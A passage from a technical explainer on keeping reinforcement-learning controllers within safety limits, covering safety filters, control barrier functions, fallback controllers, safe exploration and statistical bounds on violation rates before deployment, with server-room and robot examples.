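Clipping and masking both enforce action limits exactly. Clipping suits limits on a number, such as a price. When the policy chooses from a list of options, masking sets the probability of each forbidden option to zero and scales up the rest. For example, if a policy gives three settings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is forbidden, the new probabilities are about 0.71, 0 and 0.29.

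For an outcome limit, a team could train a classifier on past records to predict which options are unsafe, then mask those options. Dalal and colleagues mention this as easier than handling a controller with a continuous range of settings, which has infinitely many options to check. The mask is only as reliable as its classifier, so it belongs with the safety filters.

Clipping an action does not ensure a safe outcome. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) commanded a simulated humanoid robot to walk fast. In 84% of runs a joint went past its limits, and in the other 16% parts of the robot came too close to each other. Clipping the motor torques (turning forces) kept them within their permitted range but did not prevent these failures.

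When a program changes an action, the training records should contain the action that reached the equipment. Otherwise the learner attributes the resulting temperature to a fan speed that was never used.

### A filter that makes the smallest change

The filter of Dalal and colleagues predicts the cost of an action and, if the prediction is too high, makes the smallest change that brings it down to the limit. The prediction is linear in the action:

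predicted cost = b + g · a

Here a is the action, which may have several components, such as individual fan speeds. The vector g gives the change in cost per unit of each component, and b is the part of the cost that the action does not affect. Both g and b depend on the current state. A small neural network learns g from past records.

Let u be the action the policy proposes. The filter looks for the a that minimises ½‖a − u‖², half the squared distance from u, subject to b + g · a ≤ τ. The solution takes four steps:

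1. If u already meets the limit, the filter leaves it alone.
2. If not, the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, so b + g · a = τ.
3. The shortest way there is along g, the direction in which the cost changes fastest. So a = u − λg for some number λ.
4. Substituting this into the equation in step 2 gives b + g · u − λ(g · g) = τ, which can be solved for λ.

The result, covering both cases, is

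λ = max(0, (b + g · u − τ) / (g · g))

a = u − λg

The top of the fraction is the predicted excess over the limit. The calculation takes about three lines of code.

Suppose a server room has a limit of 25 °C and a predicted temperature of 27 − 0.05a, where a is the fan speed in percent. The policy proposes 30%, which gives 25.5 °C, an excess of 0.5 degrees. Since g is −0.05, g · g is 0.0025 and λ is 0.5 / 0.0025 = 200. The new speed is 30 + 200 × 0.05 = 40%, and the prediction is exactly 25 °C. If the prediction may be off by 0.3 degrees, the filter should aim for 24.7 °C. The excess is then 0.8 degrees, λ is 0.8 / 0.0025 = 320 and the speed is 46%.

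The same formula enforces a known limit on a sum. Suppose two pumps may run at a combined maximum of 120% and the policy proposes 80% for each. The excess is 40, g is (1, 1) and λ is 20, so each pump runs at 60%. Clipping each pump to its own maximum would not enforce this combined limit.

The smallest change is not always the best one. The formula treats a one-unit change in any component as equally large, so an engineer who combines fan speeds in percent with water temperatures in degrees has to choose sensible scales. The formula also leaves out energy use. The chiller-plant program avoided both problems by comparing many permitted combinations, but this takes far more computation.

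### What the filter assumes

The margin protects the room only if the prediction errors are smaller than the margin. The model's quality depends partly on its training data. Dalal and colleagues compared data in which the action changed at random at every step with data in which one random action lasted a whole episode. Training on whole-episode actions gave more accurate predictions but a worse filter. As in the chiller plants, a low average error did not show that the model had learned the effect of the action.

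Their model also sets b to the current reading, which assumes the reading stays the same when the action is zero. A server room warms up with its fans off, so b should be the temperature the model predicts with the fans off, 27 °C in the example.

The filter predicts only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues left room for inertia by making it start correcting before the object reached a wall. In the ball tasks, the walls were at 0 and 1, but the filter used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. This kind of margin works if the system responds within a few steps. If the delay is longer, the filter has to predict far enough ahead to cover it.

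The formula also assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. If the fans must run at 46% or more to keep the room cool and at 44% or less to keep the air pressure down, correcting for one limit breaks the other. With several limits, the program needs a quadratic programming solver, which finds the closest action that meets all of them, if one exists. Even with one limit, the formula may give a fan speed that the fans can't reach. If the predicted temperature were 31 − 0.05a, the formula would give a speed of 120%, and running the fans at full speed would leave the room at 26 °C, which is 1 °C above the limit.

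Dalal and colleagues recorded no violations with the filter in any of the four tasks, each run ten times from different random starts. In the spaceship tasks, only the filtered policy learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again. The policy also gradually learned the filter's manoeuvres and needed fewer corrections. These simulation results don't prove that the limit always holds, and the simulated physics suits a linear one-step model.

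### Control barrier functions

A machine can be within its limit and still be approaching it too fast to stop. A control barrier function deals with this by restricting the speed of approach. Let h be the distance left to the limit. The controller must choose actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive number that the engineer sets. For a room with a limit of 25 °C and k = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 0.2 degrees a minute at 23 °C, 0.1 at 24 °C and 0.01 at 24.9 °C. The room can approach the limit but never cross it, because h stays at or above its starting value times e^(−kt).

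This works directly when the controller sets the speed of approach. A robot's motors set acceleration, and the position responds later, so the rule has to take the current speed into account. One version of the rule that Muraccioli and colleagues use is

acceleration ≤ −k × v + (k²/4) × d

where v is the speed towards the limit and d is the distance left. With k = 10, a joint that moves at 1 radian per second may still speed up when 0.5 radians remain, because the limit on its acceleration is −10 + 12.5 = 2.5. When 0.2 radians remain, the limit is −10 + 5 = −5, so the joint must brake. The rule has to apply before the joint picks up too much speed. At 2 radians per second with 0.2 left, it demands braking of 15, and a joint that brakes no harder than the rule requires still overshoots slightly.

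Their filter applies rules of this kind to a whole robot. In each control cycle, it does the following:

1. It takes the torques that the policy's command would produce.
2. It estimates outside forces and errors in the robot model from recent motion.
3. It solves a quadratic program to find the joint accelerations that stay closest to the policy's command while meeting every limit on torque, joint speed, joint position and distance between body parts.
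4. It converts those accelerations back into torques and sends them to the motors.

Engineers can change the limits without retraining the policy. Muraccioli and colleagues also calculate that if model errors change a joint's acceleration by at most e, its speed can exceed the limit by at most e/k, provided it starts within the limit. With e = 2 and k = 10, the excess is at most 0.2 radians per second, so an engineer could lower the speed limit by that amount as a safety margin.

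### The filter on real robots

Muraccioli and colleagues first tested the filter on a seven-joint robot arm, using a published policy trained without safety limits. In ordinary movements the filter made no measurable difference. When they started the arm from an unfamiliar posture, the unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filtered policy stayed within the limits.

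Keeping the limits was harder on a walking humanoid with 19 joints. The table shows violations per second on the real robot for two versions of the filter. One stays close to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would cause.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
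| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% in the better version, but nearly all of that drop came from torque, an action limit that clipping could also have enforced. Speed violations fell only slightly in one version and rose in the other. The runs lasted about a minute each, so these differences could be due to chance. The better version still broke a speed limit about 48 times a minute.

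In simulation, both versions removed every violation. The real robot's weight differed from its official model by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight, and the team could only partly correct the model. The filter's estimate of outside forces also lags when a foot hits the ground. The result agrees with the error analysis, which predicts small violations when the model is imperfect.

The experiment also tests training-time methods. Training penalised torque violations by sometimes ending the episode, but on the real robot the policy alone still broke the torque limit about nine times a second.

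### When no action meets every limit

The filter's guarantee no longer holds when the quadratic program has no solution. When Muraccioli and colleagues simulated the humanoid on uneven ground, this happened at a rate of about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. They tried having the motors resist the joints' motion until a solution existed again, and they tried temporarily returning to the policy's own command with clipped torques. Neither response kept the robot on its feet significantly longer than the other.

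They suggest ranking the limits as a better approach for future work. The filter would protect joint positions and prevent collisions first, and relax the torque and speed limits if necessary. A server room needs a similar ranking. If the room stays at 26 °C even with the fans at full speed, the software could keep them at that speed and move computing work elsewhere, but only if it is connected to the system that assigns the work.

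A filter also enforces only the limits that engineers have specified. When the simulated humanoid had to walk fast, the filter prevented all joint and collision violations and the robot lasted about 20% longer, but every run then ended in a fall, which none of the limits covered.

### Fallback controllers

Dalal and colleagues write that critical systems usually have a monitor that stops the learned policy when the system gets close to a limit and switches to a cautious, less efficient controller. That controller runs the system until it is well away from the limit. A filter makes these takeovers less frequent, so the policy can run more of the time.

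The fallback must take over while it can still keep the system within the limit. Suppose a server room has a limit of 25 °C, warms by at most 0.5 degrees between five-minute readings, and responds to extra cooling after 10 minutes. If the fallback takes over at 24.0 °C, the room may reach 25.0 °C before the cooling takes effect, which is just within the limit. But if the fallback does not take over at 23.6 °C, the next reading could be 24.1 °C, and the room could then reach 25.1 °C. The fallback must therefore take over at any reading above 23.5 °C. This calculation assumes that the maximum rate of warming is correct and that the cooling equipment works.

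Control should return to the policy at a lower temperature, perhaps 22 °C, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating. At the chiller plants, a person had to approve the return. The monitor should use measured temperatures rather than the filter's predictions, so that one bad model cannot disable both protections. A faulty sensor could still disable both, which is a reason to add a second one.

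Some systems have an easy fallback. A shop can return to its previous price list if those prices are still legal, and a notification system can send nothing. A walking robot has no such option, because switching off its motors makes it fall.

### Why learning needs a known safe action

A filter needs a model built with data from varied actions. But a learner that knows nothing about costs may break the limit with its first action, and no algorithm can prevent this. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" when the limit applies from the first round. If that action's exact cost and reward are unknown, the learner can first repeat it for a while to measure them.

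A safe action is useful only if it leads to others. A fan that is safe at 60% can try 58%, and the result says something about 55%. If the options are three unrelated machines, running the safe one reveals nothing about the other two, and the first use of either is a gamble. Pacchiano and colleagues prove their result for costs that are linear in the action's features and for sets of actions in which the learner can go any part of the way from the safe action towards another. (The electricity prices had this property, and the short list of advertising bids did not.)

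A limit on the policy's mean cost lets the learner avoid this problem by mixing actions at random. Suppose the limit τ is 0.5, the safe action costs 0.4 and no action can cost more than 1. The learner can try an unknown action with a probability of 1/6, because the mean cost is then at most 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. However, the unknown action may still cost 1 when the learner takes it. That may be acceptable when the learner is choosing a message to send to a customer, but not when it is controlling a cold room.

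### Optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs

Once the learner has a safe action, it has to explore without breaking the limit. The algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, like the electricity-pricing one, keeps a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. It chooses the action with the highest plausible reward among those whose highest plausible cost is within the threshold.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the learner has these estimates:

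| Action | Estimated reward | Highest plausible reward | Estimated cost | Highest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Two-thirds of the way to B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

B looks best and its estimated cost is within the limit of 0.50, but its actual cost could be as high as 0.55, so the learner is not yet allowed to choose it. The learner can go two-thirds of the way from the safe action towards B, where the highest plausible cost is exactly 0.50. Observing the cost there also narrows the range of plausible costs for B, so B may soon be permitted.

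The cost check can exclude the best action for a long time, and ordinary optimism does not make up for this. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore enlarge the reward ranges more than the cost ranges. This draws the learner towards actions near the edge of the permitted set, where it learns the most about which other actions are safe.

### How the safe action affects the lost reward

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best safe action. Let r₀ and c₀ be the mean reward and cost of the known safe action, with all mean rewards and costs between 0 and 1. For T decisions and actions described by d features, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than

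(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T

if we leave out constants and logarithms. Because of the square root, 100 times as many decisions produce only about ten times the total loss, so the average loss per decision shrinks.

The factor in brackets shows the effect of the limit. With r₀ = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, it is 1 + 0.4/0.1 = 5 when the safe action's cost is 0.4, and 1 + 0.4/0.4 = 2 when that cost is 0.1. The full theorem has a 2 in front of the fraction, which makes these values 9 and 3. A safe action with a lower cost leaves more room to explore. In the table above, the learner could go two-thirds of the way to B, but from a safe action with a cost of 0.1 it could go eight-ninths of the way.

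It can therefore be worth giving up some reward for a more cautious starting point. If the action with a cost of 0.1 earned a reward of only 0.2, the factor would be 1 + 0.8/0.4 = 3, still below 5. These are upper bounds, so they do not predict actual losses, but some dependence on the gap between c₀ and τ is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any algorithm must lose at least about (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) over a long enough run. With r₀ = 0.6, this is about 2 when the gap is 0.1 and about 190 when it is 0.01. A company whose existing system runs right at its limit should look for a more cautious setting before it starts learning.

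The safety guarantee covers all rounds together with high probability, but only for the mean cost of each action.

### Methods that forbid violations while learning

Shi and colleagues extend this approach to decisions that affect later states. Their learner starts with a known safe way of running the whole sequence and keeps to it for an initial period. It then estimates each cost pessimistically and works backwards from the last step, as in the cold room, to find actions that leave every later step safe. They prove that, with high probability, the learner stays within the limit at every step.

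Looking ahead makes exploration more difficult. The learner may have to reject a good setting in the first hour only because it knows too little about the second hour. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for choices that reduce uncertainty about other steps. The proof that the regret stays low also assumes that similar actions have similar rewards and lead to similar later states. A machine that trips when a setting goes slightly too far violates this assumption.

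Limits that change over time need another assumption, a bound on how much they can change between rounds. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) considers a learner that finds out each round's limit only after it has acted. If the limit can change by at most δ between rounds, the learner can stay safe by tightening the last limit by δ and staying within the result. For example, if a power line could carry 80 units in the last hour and its capacity changes by at most 2 units an hour, a load of 78 is safe. If the learner also has a known safe starting point, it never violates the limit in any round.

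The assumption is strong because, after each round, the learner needs feedback on how the limit would have applied to every action, not just the one it took. The margin also reduces the reward in every round, so the average loss shrinks to zero only if the changes in the limit become small overall.

### Methods that only bound the total violation

Other methods do not require a known safe action, but they accept some violations. Zuo and colleagues assume only that some safe policy exists. Their learner estimates cost optimistically rather than pessimistically, treating an action as possibly safe until there is evidence that it is unsafe. The total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so violations become rarer or smaller over time. Wei and colleagues prove a similar bound and argue that bold early exploration makes most of the later period safer. They also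 show that, without prior knowledge, growth at about this rate is unavoidable in the worst case.

Such a bound may mean little in practice. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound of Zuo and colleagues for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes is

H√(SAK) + S²AH²

For a small controller with 10 states, 3 settings and 24 steps a day, the first term of the bound is about 2,500 over a year and the second is 172,800. With costs between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the total violation could not exceed 24 × 365 × 0.5 = 4,380, even if every step broke the limit as badly as possible. The bound therefore rules out nothing in the first year, although the learner may do much better than the bound.

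An operator whose limit protects food, equipment or a power supply could accept only methods that forbid violations. It would gain little from methods that allow them anyway, because most sites already have a controller that can supply the safe action. The main exceptions are new plants with no history and sites whose old controller already breaks the limit.

Methods that bound only the total are reasonable where each breach does little harm, as with a slightly warm office, or where the learner can train in a simulator or a test room. Even there, most violations happen early, when staff and customers trust the system least, so the operator should consider their timing.

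### Learning on real hardware

Few studies have tried safe exploration on physical machines. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a fast remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second, despite delays in the steering and in the cameras that tracked the car. The learner got its initial policy from records of real drives and then continued to learn on the car.

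It used several models that all fitted the data, rather than one, and accepted a policy only if the policy met the limit in every model. If three models predict costs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 and the limit is 0.5, the average of 0.47 would pass, but the policy is rejected because the third prediction is above the limit. In three repetitions, the car improved on the initial policy and kept to its limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

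The limit applied to the expected total energy the car lost in collisions over a whole drive, so one hard collision could be offset by other drives without any. Vignola and colleagues leave per-step limits to future work. They also had to return the car to the start after each drive, and a plant that runs continuously can't be reset this way.

The other robot results from 2026 do not involve learning on the machine. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and transferred them to a humanoid and a small drone. The drone avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Their theory bounds the violations during training, but they acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of its conditions, including the number of practice runs per update. Muraccioli and colleagues added a filter to policies that were already trained.

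The chiller-plant trials are closer to what an industrial operator needs because the policy explored on real equipment under per-step limits, although it sometimes violated them.

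## Estimating the violation rate before deployment

Filters and fallback controllers make breaches rarer, but the operator still needs to know how many to expect before letting a policy take control. A trial on the real equipment gives the most direct evidence. Even a long trial without a breach doesn't rule out a fairly high breach rate, so teams also use old records, simulators and deliberate searches for failures.

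### What a clean trial shows

Suppose a policy breaks the limit with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that n steps pass without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that a clean trial leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, and the approximation is good when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report lists no complications.

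The data-centre policy ran for 2,000 hours without a breach, so the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015 breaches an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so up to about 13 breaches a year remain compatible with the data. Counting five-minute steps instead of hours gives the same result, because the trial and the year both contain twelve times as many steps as hours. The true rate may be zero, but to show that it is at most one breach a year, the operator would need three years without a breach, or one such year in each of three identical rooms.

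If the trial does include breaches, the same reasoning gives a higher bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated how many independent test runs would show, with 90% confidence, that at most 5% of runs fail:

| Failures seen | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

A tester has to choose one row before testing. Suppose a tester instead checks the results after 45 runs and passes the policy if there are no failures, continues to 77 runs if needed and allows one failure, then continues to 105 if needed and allows two. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs would pass one of the three checks about 18% of the time, instead of 10%. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs while certification still looks feasible, but their bound doesn't allow for this. Some other bounds do,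 including one described below.

A count of breaches also ignores how close the readings came to the limit. With a limit of 25 °C, a trial that peaked at 23 °C is more reassuring than one that peaked at 24.9 °C, although the 3/n bound is the same for both. But even low readings during normal operation give little information about what happens when a fan fails.

### Why the bound may be too low

Breaches tend to come in groups. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons: a system's inputs can drift into a region where it fails and stay there, one failure can corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions can gradually become more demanding. They use a model with two numbers, the overall probability x that a step fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The chance of a clean trial is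 then roughly e^(−n(1 − λ)x), and the 95% bound on x becomes

x ≈ 3 / (n(1 − λ))

With λ = 0.9, a breach lasts ten steps on average and the bound is ten times higher. For the data centre, the bound still allows only about 13 separate incidents a year, but each would last 50 minutes on average, for a total of 11 hours above the limit.

The season can matter more. Suppose 10% of the year's hours are hot, and the policy breaks the limit in 1% of those hours and never at other times. It will cause about nine breaches a year, but a trial in mild weather will show none, however long it lasts. The data-centre policy took control of all the cooling units only in the autumn, so its record is little evidence of how it would control them all in a heatwave.

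Changes to the system also weaken the evidence. Hours under an earlier version of the policy, or with fewer units under its control, are only indirect evidence about the final system. If only 500 of the 2,000 hours had been run on the final system, those hours alone would be consistent with up to 53 breaches a year. Retraining the policy or replacing a sensor resets the count of hours to zero, unless engineers can argue that the change doesn't affect the limit.

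A long clean record can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao calculate the least confidence that the evidence justifies for an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In their example, the assessor is initially 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, the justified confidence rises and then falls, because an extremely long clean run might mean that the tests are too easy or that the check for failures doesn't work. A temperature sensor stuck at 22 °C, for example, would give a perfect record. Before relying on a clean trial, the operator should therefore heat the sensor and confirm that the system logs a breach.

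### From one step to a year

If a policy breaks the limit with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one breach in T independent steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T

For five-minute steps and p = 0.0001, this gives:

| Period | Steps | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 288 | 2.8% |
| 30 days | 8,640 | 58% |
| One year | 105,120 | more than 99.99% |

Grouping lowers these figures because the same number of bad steps falls into fewer, longer incidents. With λ = 0.9, the chance for 30 days is about 8%.

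If steps are independent, the per-step violation probability p must be no more than about 0.0000005 to keep the chance of any violation in a year below 5%. Showing this by trial alone would take about 6 million steps without a violation, or 58 years. An operator with such a strict limit needs other evidence, or a proof, which would rest on its own assumptions.

### Records from the old system

Records from the existing controller show how often it broke the limit and which weather and loads the site experiences. They don't show what would have happened after actions the controller never took. This gap led the chiller-plant models, for example, to ignore the settings.

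Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. In its basic form, it gives each recorded outcome a weight:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy / its probability under the old one

Suppose the old system chose a low fan speed in 10% of steps and a high speed in 90%, and the new policy would choose each half the time. Low-speed records then get a weight of 5, and high-speed records a weight of about 0.56. If 100 of 1,000 records are at low speed, and the only breaches are in four of those 100, the estimated breach rate for the new policy is 4 × 5 / 1,000 = 2%. The estimate depends on those four records, and with two breaches instead of four it would be 1%.

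If the old system never chose the low speed, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Most conventional controllers have this problem, as the rules at the chiller plants did. The operator would first have to add some randomness to the old controller, within its limits, and record the probability of each action.

The records must also include whatever influenced the choice of action. Rawat lists this requirement, called sequential exchangeability, among the conditions for a causal interpretation. Suppose technicians raise the fan speed by hand when they hear a bearing failing, but the log doesn't record the noise. High fan speeds will then appear alongside high temperatures, and the estimate will wrongly favour low speeds.

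### How many records a rare event needs

Off-policy evaluation works best for averages, because every record contributes to them, while most records contribute nothing to an estimate of a rare breach. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) measures this effect for policies that send each question to one of five language models and must keep the cost within a budget. It compares 32 candidate policies at 95% confidence. The table gives the number of records needed for a 90% chance of certifying a policy.

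| Permitted share over budget | Log with all choices random | Log with 20% of choices random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 50,300 |

For a simplified family of problems, they also prove that the required number grows in proportion to

W × u × ln(K/δ) / γ²

Here W is the largest weight, u is the permitted share over budget, K is the number of candidate policies, δ is the accepted chance of certifying an unsafe policy, and γ is the gap between u and the policy's true share. If the true share is always half of what is permitted, γ is u/2 and the number of records required grows as W/u, so a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many records. By that rule, certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 860,000 records even if choices were fully random, which few plants would allow.

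The result also depends on which data the company keeps. Some summaries record which action the system took only when the cost stayed within budget, so nobody can tell which actions caused the overruns. With these summaries, certifying the 5% limit took 26,700 records instead of 1,900, and 300,000 were not enough for the 1% limit. Bourigault and Bourigault show that storing two more totals for each candidate, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares, recovers the better result without new data.

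Their results cover single decisions. For a sequence of decisions, off-policy evaluation has to multiply the weights of all the steps so far. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 24 steps is 1.1²⁴, or about 10. After 288 steps, a day of five-minute decisions, it is more than 800 billion, so one day's record could outweigh all the others.

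### Testing a new policy on old records

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, keep the weights manageable by training each new policy in a simulator to stay close to the current one. Their method, Dejavu, then tests it before it ever acts on the real system:

1. It fixes the new policy, so that the test data cannot influence its training.
2. It takes records of the current policy on the real system and weights the costs as above, with a ceiling on each accumulated weight.
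3. It calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected total cost, in which later costs count for less. The bound stays valid however often the operator checks it, so data collection can stop as soon as the test succeeds.
4. It deploys the new policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the current policy stays in control.

A company that updates its policy every month also faces a risk that builds up over many tests. Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for this risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the allowance, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1. If the allowance is 5%, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below 5%, however many updates follow. A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but its policies may need more real data to pass, or may never pass.

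The guarantee depends on the ceiling. If the true weights exceed it, the method underestimates the cost, and a policy can look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess give a way to detect this. Without the ceiling, the weights average 1 at every step, so a clearly lower average means that the ceiling is removing part of the cost.

Dejavu counts a policy as "safe" if its expected total cost is within a limit, so it doesn't certify individual steps. An operator could set the cost to 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, but the bound would be very loose. Even with no breaches in the records, it would be at least about 3w/n, where n is the number of recorded runs and w is the largest weighted cost that one run could have. With 24 steps a day, a weight ceiling of 10 and no discounting, w is 240, so a thousand days without a breach would show only that the new policy causes at most 0.72 breaches a day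 on average. A direct trial of the same length, also without a breach, would bound the share of days with a breach at 0.3%.

### Simulators and the size of their errors

A simulator can run a policy through heatwaves and equipment failures at no risk, but estimating the policy's failure rate still takes many runs if failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy controlling a Go2 robot. At that rate, the policy fails on average once every 2,800 runs or so. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes about 100 failures, or 280,000 runs.

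Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, reduce the amount of simulation needed when the tester can simulate parts of a process separately. They use a small pilot study to find which parts most affect the worst outcomes, then devote the remaining runs to those parts.

Running the simulator more times doesn't correct its errors, and small errors matter most near the limit. Suppose a policy keeps a simulated server room at 24.4 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, and the limit is 25 °C. If temperatures are normally distributed, the simulated room exceeds the limit in 0.13% of steps. An error of 0.2 degrees would probably seem acceptable in a check of average accuracy, but if the real room is that much warmer, it exceeds the limit in 2.3% of steps, about 17 times as often.

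Training makes this worse. A policy that saves energy by running close to the limit will move towards situations where the simulator underestimates the temperature, because there it appears to save energy safely. Simulator tests should therefore cover the conditions the new policy creates, especially near the limit, as well as the old controller's records.

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes a team that limited the movement of a robot's grippers to limit the force on a component. In simulation, a 2 cm limit kept the force below 30 newtons. This relation did not hold on the real hardware, which differed from the model, and the same policy could squeeze too hard. The team tightened the limit to 1.5 cm and 1 cm and trained the policy for another 200,000 steps, which prevented damage.

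*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) puts a bound on the effect of such errors:

real expected cost ≤ d + L × ε

Here d is the limit used in training, ε is the average error in the simulator's estimated settings, and L is the most the cost can change per unit of error. With d = 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the real expected cost could be as high as 0.7. More real data reduces ε. L is hard to determine, as in the bidding example, and the bound covers the expected total cost, not the cost at each step.

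Another approach is to train the policy in many versions of the simulator. *SPiDR* (2025) adds a penalty wherever the versions predict different outcomes, which discourages the policy from entering poorly understood situations. This works only if the real system falls within the range the versions cover. If every version omits the heat from a nearby machine, they will all predict the same wrong temperature.

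### How small disturbances change the result

GS and colleagues tested how a simulated robot performs when its sensors and motors are less accurate than in training. The method only needs to send the policy readings and observe its actions, so a buyer can use it on a supplier's product. A run counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting missed goals prevents a policy from passing by stopping early and doing nothing.

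In one navigation task, the best of four policies failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs. Sensor errors at an intensity of 5% of each reading's range raised the failure rate to 38.9%. Most of these failures occurred because the robot didn't reach the goal, but the share of runs that exceeded the safety budget also rose, from 2.1% to 11.2%. A simulation without sensor errors would not have revealed either increase. Random errors in the motor commands, at twice the intensity of the sensor errors, hardly changed the original 2.9% failure rate.

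The certificate depended heavily on the size of the safety budget. Under a milder set of disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100, 20% with a budget of 50 and 48% with a budget of 25. The pass mark was 5%, so only the budget of 100 passed. Because the budget was cumulative, these results do not show whether the robot would keep a per-step limit.

The same policy also shows why average cost is a poor guide. It was trained to keep its average total cost at 25 and averaged 29 in the undisturbed test, yet about 1 run in 50 cost more than 100. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) therefore uses the average of the worst 10% of runs. This measure is stricter, but lower-cost runs within that 10% can still offset a high-cost one. If nine of the ten worst runs in 100 have a cost of 20 and the other has a cost of 70, their average is 25, and the policy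 meets a limit of 25.

### Searching for failures

A tester can search for conditions that make the policy fail, such as a sensor fault during a heatwave, instead of sampling ordinary days. A few hundred runs of such a search can find failures that a million random tests might miss. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the policy never breaks the limit, and it gives engineers something to fix. But the share of search runs that fail is not a breach rate, because the search targets difficult conditions.

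A tester who knows how common each condition is can weight the test results to estimate the violation rate in normal use. Suppose a sensor fault occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and the tester simulates 500 days with the fault and 500 without. The policy breaks the limit on 100 of the faulty days and on none of the others. That is 10% of the simulated days, but the estimated rate in normal use is 0.001 × 100/500, or 0.02% of days.

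The uncertainty is much larger than this estimate suggests. The 500 simulated days without a fault had no breaches, but that is still consistent with a breach rate as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, and nearly all real operation is fault-free. The search reduced the uncertainty only for days with faults. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses part of this problem by always drawing some runs from ordinary conditions. This keeps the weights bounded, so a failure that the search missed cannot receive an enormous weight.

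The estimated rate also depends on the assumed frequency of the fault. If the sensor fails on 1 day in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times as high. Maintenance records may show how often sensors fail, but few plants have enough history to estimate how often a heatwave coincides with a pump failure.

### How DEPLOY-RL reaches a decision

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine simulation, a search for failures and statistical calibration in one procedure for deciding whether to deploy a trained policy, reject it or abstain. They tested it on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Each run of the mill lasts 480 one-minute steps, and the paper's weight and moisture must stay within 2% and 1.5% of their targets, respectively.

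The operator first specifies a stress distribution, which describes the conditions the policy must handle and how common each one is. In the experiments, 70% of conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, with sensor noise, delays or drift in the mill. Each simulated run receives a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

The tail risk measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and the recovery time is measured as a fraction of the run's length. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. A policy is unsafe if it fails under more than 5% of the conditions in the stress distribution.

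The procedure has four stages:

1. Search. The program simulates the policy under 50 conditions and fits a statistical model that predicts the score, with an uncertainty, for conditions it hasn't tried. It then repeatedly picks the next condition to simulate.
2. Prediction. A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns the search results into a predicted risk, p̂, between 0 and 1.
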